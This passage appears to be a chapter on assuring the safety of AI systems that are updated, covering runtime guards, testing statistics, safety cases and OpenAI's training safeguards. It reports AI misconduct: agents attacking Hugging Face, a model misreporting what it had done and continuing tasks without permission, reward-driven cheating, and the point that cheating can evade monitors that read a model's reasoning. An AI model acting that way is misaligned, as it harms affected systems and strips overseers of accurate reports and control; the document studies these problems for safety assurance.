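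Holzmann's rules limit a program's states so that a tool can analyse them. With a language model, even the possible inputs are too numerous to analyse. A prompt of only 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 can take 10^500 forms. Limiting the outputs is easier. If the delivery firm's model can only output £4 or £9, it may output the wrong price, but it can't output £900.

Old test results stay valid only for parts that a change cannot affect, and fine-tuning can usually affect every part of a model. Changing a prompt can also make old results unreliable, as the word limit in Claude Code's prompt did.

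A simple fallback carries over best because it doesn't depend on the model. For example, a trained model can fly a drone while an ordinary navigation program checks the drone's position and takes over if the drone leaves its permitted airspace. Bloomfield and Rushby consider this kind of fallback assurable because neither the check nor the correction uses machine learning.

### Why testing does not replace understanding

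Engineers justify great confidence in aircraft software, although doing so by testing alone would take far too long. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that engineers first examine the design until they have good reason to think it contains few or no dangerous faults. With that prior confidence, each hour of testing provides much stronger evidence.

Suppose engineers are 95% sure that a program has no fault that could cause a serious failure, and it then runs for 1,000 hours without one. Even if they assume the worst about the other 5%, the chance of another 10,000 hours without such a failure is at least 96%. If they had known nothing about the program before that run, Littlewood and Strigini's formula would put the chance at 1,000/11,000, or about 9%. With the higher starting confidence, the engineers can use a successful first year in service to justify the second, and so on.

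Nobody can examine a trained model's design in this way. Training finds parameters that work on the examples, and no strong method guarantees that they will work on similar cases. Bloomfield and Rushby add that the usual benchmarks are not statistically valid tests, because they don't draw cases at random in the proportions that occur in real use.

Self-driving cars show how much testing would be necessary. Human driving in the United States results in a little over 10 deaths per billion miles. To show with 95% confidence that a self-driving car causes fewer than one death per billion miles, testers would need about 3 billion miles without a death. A thousand cars driving day and night at 30 miles an hour would take more than 11 years to drive that far, and the developers would want to update the software before then. The public may expect even more, since a former head of Volkswagen said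 a tenfold improvement was "nowhere near good enough".

Bloomfield and Rushby therefore want to trust the model as little as possible and rely on simpler parts around it, as in Sha's Simplex architecture. They call this the *dependability* perspective. The alternative, the *trustworthiness* perspective, is to make the model itself reliable through training and testing. They accept that many systems need some of both.

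### A guard that has to see

Suppose a trained model drives one of the delivery firm's vans. Programmers add a checker that overrides the model whenever the van might not stop before the nearest obstacle. At 20 metres per second, the van travels 10 metres during a half-second delay before braking. If the brakes then reduce its speed by 8 metres per second every second, it needs another 20²/(2 × 8) = 25 metres to stop. The checker therefore brakes when an obstacle is 35 metres ahead. Programmers can prove that this calculation is correct, and the firm can retrain the driving model every week without affecting the proof.

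But the checker needs the distance to the nearest obstacle as input. If that distance comes from a trained model that interprets the camera images, and the model fails to detect a pedestrian, the checker will not brake for them. The proof is still valid, because it covers only what the checker does with the distance it receives. If the driving model relies on the same camera model, retraining that camera model even slightly can make both the driving model and the checker fail.

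A fatal accident in Arizona in 2018 shows how perception can fail even when the sensors work. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, an Uber self-driving car first detected a woman walking a bicycle 5.6 seconds before it hit her. Using radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light), the car classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle, "other" and "unknown". Because the classification kept changing, the software never established which way she was moving. Developers now have better methods for combining sensor data, but Bloomfield and Rushby say nobody knows how to provide assurance for those either.

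A guard can use conventional radar and emergency braking instead of trained perception. This is easier to assure but crude. Forward collisions are only one kind of accident, and tests by the American Automobile Association found that current emergency braking systems did nothing to prevent sideways collisions at intersections. A simple guard can also brake unnecessarily. If the main system recognises a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it, the guard might detect only an obstruction and slam on the brakes.

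Bloomfield and Rushby propose putting a second AI system, with its own perception, between the main system and the simple guard. In the box example, this system could change lanes early as a precaution. It has to be good enough to make emergency stops rare, but not reliable enough to ensure safety. Bloomfield and Rushby warn against multiplying the failure rates of the two AI systems, because some situations are hard for both, much as Knight and Leveson's students made the same mistakes. Probably no test set included a case like the one in San Francisco, where a car with a human driver threw a pedestrian under a self-driving taxi, which then dragged the victim several yards.

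Designers can also make the job easier. An automated shuttle bus on its own fenced track does not need to recognise cyclists.

Guards for language models have a similar problem with perception. A conventional tool can check code against a formal specification, but a guard has to interpret a paragraph of advice to decide whether it is harmful, and this usually requires another trained model.

### Parnas's case against programs that usually work

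Parnas objected to relying on such components in important systems at all. In *The Real Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2017), he criticized heuristic programs, which follow rules of thumb based on experience rather than theory. People can use such rules safely because most people won't follow a rule when doing so would be stupid, but computers carry out their programs regardless. He concluded, "We cannot trust a device unless we know how it works."

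His best argument is that a program that almost always works can be dangerous because people learn to depend on it. They may not notice when it fails, or may no longer be able to manage without it. Good results can also be misleading. Around 1964, a student named Robert Dupchak built a box that consistently beat his colleagues at a guessing game, and they thought it must be very intelligent. The box only predicted that patterns in their past moves would repeat, so anyone who knew how it worked could beat it.

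Parnas underestimated what trained models could do. He wrote that artificial neural networks could perform simple tasks and that conventional programs were generally more efficient. Language models now write software and legal documents. Their success does not show whether they can be trusted, which was his question, and by his argument that question is now more important.

Parnas allowed heuristics for choosing among several acceptable solutions and for speeding up a search that will either find a solution or establish that there is none. The first exception also covers a model behind a guard that blocks every unacceptable command, because the model then only chooses among acceptable ones. Parnas therefore disagrees with Bloomfield and Rushby less about the model than about whether a guard can recognise everything it should block. They also agree about making the job easier. Parnas describes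 a laboratory that could not build a robot to find tools in a heap, so the workers began handing each tool to the robot, which stored it and remembered where it was.

### Constraints on the organisation

A reliable model can still do harm if an organisation uses it badly. Dobbe's example is a model that predicts where crimes will occur. Its developers may remove a measured bias from the predictions, but police may keep making more arrests in neighbourhoods they already patrol heavily. Those arrests then become training data for the next version.

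Following Leveson, Dobbe starts from the states that the whole system, including its users, must never enter. Whoever or whatever controls the system needs a goal that includes safety limits, the power to act, feedback, and an accurate model of the process. In 2016, a Tesla driver died in Florida when the car's Autopilot did not brake for a lorry crossing the road. Investigators found that Autopilot could not identify such a lorry, and that its design let drivers stop paying attention for long periods. Dobbe suggests using the vision system only in situations where its errors are not dangerous, a restriction that does not require better vision.

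In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the authorities used a risk classification system to help decide whom to suspect of fraud, and they wrongly accused more than 26,000 families. Dobbe argues that the designers should have considered what a false accusation would do to a family. They could then have required a proper way to contest it, which would protect families even if an update made the classifications worse.

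Constraints of this kind apply even if nobody understands the model. For example, in Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, someone could have been responsible for confirming that the machines were offline. But these constraints rely on people following them, and Dobbe cites research suggesting that human oversight can become automatic approval. He also prefers explicit safety limits to estimates of probability, so a regulator can't use his method to estimate how often a system will fail. Like Dobbe, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend Leveson's hazard analysis, but they want such an estimate as well.

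### Proofs about a model of the world

In 2024, Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a more ambitious approach called *guaranteed safe AI*. It combines a *world model*, which describes how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings, with a specification of which effects are acceptable. A verifier must then prove that the system meets the specification in the world model, or put an upper limit on the probability that it does not. The approach is attractive for systems that change often, because developers could require a new proof for every version. A harmful update would fail the check before release, as the deleted reset would have at the pharmacy.

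*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists several ways to pursue this goal, including turning part of what a model has learned into ordinary code that a tool can verify. This would leave some of what the model has learned out of the code. In the document's example, a physicist can usually write a program for a rocket-steering method she has discovered, but not for the image processing she uses to recognise her mother.

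In *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026), the world model is a program that people can read and check. If the program exactly reproduces rules stated in symbols, it adds no error when an agent plans with it. Any remaining error comes from the specification or from perception, which here means translating the real world into symbols. Specification and perception were also the weak points in the Warsaw landing and the Uber crash.

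Other researchers want to learn world models from experience and still be able to verify them. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues that this is feasible, citing work that measured the error in a learned model and work that guaranteed safe improvements in an agent's behaviour. However, Yu (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, reviewed 163 works and concluded that predictive accuracy alone does not show that a world model is safe. A model that is right about 999 street scenes out of 1,000 may be wrong about the one with a pedestrian. Yu adds that such errors can persist through later updates.

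Bloomfield and Rushby call guaranteed safe AI "speculative", and Anthropic wrote in 2024 that mathematically guaranteeing an AI system's safety in the real world was probably infeasible. The 2026 results don't refute either view. They support the programme best in settings where people can state all the relevant rules, which is possible for a board game or well-defined software but not for a city street.

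### The case for testing and gradual release

A more practical view is that broad testing, monitoring and gradual release are enough. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* describes running evaluations throughout training and deployment, and extending them as models and their uses change. The best argument for this approach is that nobody can list every way a general-purpose model might fail. Some failures will appear only in use, and it is better to find them while few people depend on the model.

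OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks that, during limited use inside the company, failed in ways the existing tests had not covered. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests, began monitoring whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access. The company saw this as support for gradual deployment, and the small scale probably did limit the harm, but the incident is also evidence that tests before deployment can miss failures.

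Whether gradual release is enough depends mainly on whether people can tolerate the first failure. Bloomfield and Rushby accept learning by doing where the harm from failure is tolerable, but not where it would be irreversible or catastrophic. OpenAI could withdraw a flattering chatbot within days, but it had no way to undo the break-in of July 2026, when its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face.

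OpenAI no longer relies on gradual release alone. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a safety review before each new stage, several layers of protection, and frontier training with no live internet access. The company also concluded from the Hugging Face incident that isolating models is not enough.

### Freezing a version or testing it again

*Version freezing* means keeping one version of a model instead of accepting each update, so that old test results stay relevant. Bloomfield and Rushby's year-by-year argument assumes that the future will resemble the past, and they list software updates among the things that can undermine it.

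A model with frozen parameters can still behave differently if the prompt, the connected tools or the software that runs it changes, as Claude's users found in 2025. The world can change too, as it did when the delivery firm took on a gym supplier. A frozen version also keeps all its known faults, so most companies eventually want to replace it.

They then have to evaluate the new version against the old one. According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, OpenAI did this with GPT-6.1 Astra and found that the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and had not done, and more likely to continue a task without asking the user's permission. OpenAI cancelled the release. The comparison revealed these problems because OpenAI had tests for them, which it did not have for GPT-4o's flattery.

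Rules about when to re-evaluate a model can miss small changes. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI must revise its safety reports if further training changes a model's capabilities or if new connections to other systems increase the risk. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI proposed in December 2026 that companies demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to pass a set capability limit, which would depend partly on how well the model predicts text. Harmful fine-tuning might trigger neither rule because it can leave capability scores almost unchanged, as it did in most of Domingues and colleagues' models.

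### What a safety case would have to show

An assurance case is a structured argument for a claim about a system. Bloomfield and Rushby describe it as a hierarchy in which evidence supports small claims, which support larger ones. Engineers call it a safety case when the main claim is that the system is safe. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy "in a given context". A change to either the system or the context can therefore weaken the argument.

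On 28 September 2026, while its frontier training was on hold, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. It wrote that "structured safety documentation should be required" before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" rather than a requirement, because it thought they would be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI resumed frontier training on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). By November it reported that it had introduced safety cases as a process.

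The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* summarises the first guidelines. Developers should remove training tasks that reward cheating, isolate the machines, keep records that nobody can alter, and monitor the model's actions live so that an alert can pause the run automatically. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not later use of the model inside or outside the company.

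Suppose a developer changes one reward partway through such a run. To make a sound safety case, the developer would first have to identify everything that changed, including data, prompts, tools and supporting software, and then separate evidence about the model's behaviour from evidence about its surroundings. An inspection showing that the training machines have no route to the internet is still useful if the network hasn't changed. But that evidence can weaken if the new version of the model is better at finding faults, which is one reason OpenAI continually tests its isolation with its strongest models.

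The developer would have to test the new version to get evidence about its behaviour. They would need about 30,000 runs without an unauthorised action to claim with 95% confidence that fewer than one run in 10,000 includes one, and another 30,000 after the next change. Some of the test prompts should resemble the new training data, because Dubiński and colleagues found harmful answers that appeared only with such prompts.

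The developer would also have to show that monitoring still works. OpenAI's monitors rely partly on the reasoning a model writes before it acts, and they detect cheating more easily when the model writes that it will cheat. A new reward could make such statements rarer, and fewer alerts would then not be evidence of less cheating.

Even one reward can warrant all this work, since a single reward produced the goblins and another may have contributed to GPT-4o's flattery. The work is easier to justify if most of the argument rests on permissions, isolation and simple guards that the change does not alter.

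### Predicting where a model will fail

Testing would be more efficient if developers knew where a new version was likely to fail. Parnas wanted programs to warn users whenever they were outside the range of cases they could handle. A second program can provide such warnings for a trained model, but when errors are rare, many of the warnings may be false. Suppose a model gets 2% of 10,000 answers wrong, and the second program flags 80% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones. It flags 160 wrong answers and 980 right ones, so about six in seven warnings are false, and it misses 40 errors. After the model changes, the developer has to measure those rates again.

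Bloomfield and Rushby also recommend watching for minor breaches that may precede serious failures. For example, designers might require a self-driving car to stay at least a metre from pedestrians. If the car normally comes closer on one trip in 1,000, 10,000 trips should produce about 10 breaches. Twenty breaches in the same number of trips after an update would be a strong warning, long before anyone could measure a change in the rate of collisions. This works only if the minor breaches and the collisions have related causes.

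For fine-tuned language models, Li and colleagues' distance measure gives some warning about groups of questions, but much less about individual ones.

*The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, 2026), a doctoral thesis, claims to predict one kind of failure before a model is in use. According to Guo, accuracy falls sharply once a problem requires more than a certain number of reasoning steps, and this number depends only on the model's layer count and the width of its internal representation. Across 12 model designs, the measured limit was 19 to 31 steps. Fine-tuning on ideal worked solutions recovered less than four percentage points of accuracy.

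If Guo is right, the prediction would still hold after many updates, because ordinary fine-tuning does not change the number of layers. Designers could then give longer calculations to a conventional program, and Guo reports that systems with such tools outperformed the reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1 on software tasks. However, both models date from 2025, and the claim that no amount of training can change the limit needs independent confirmation. Designers also cannot use the limit to predict failures that involve little reasoning, such as praising a user's bad idea.
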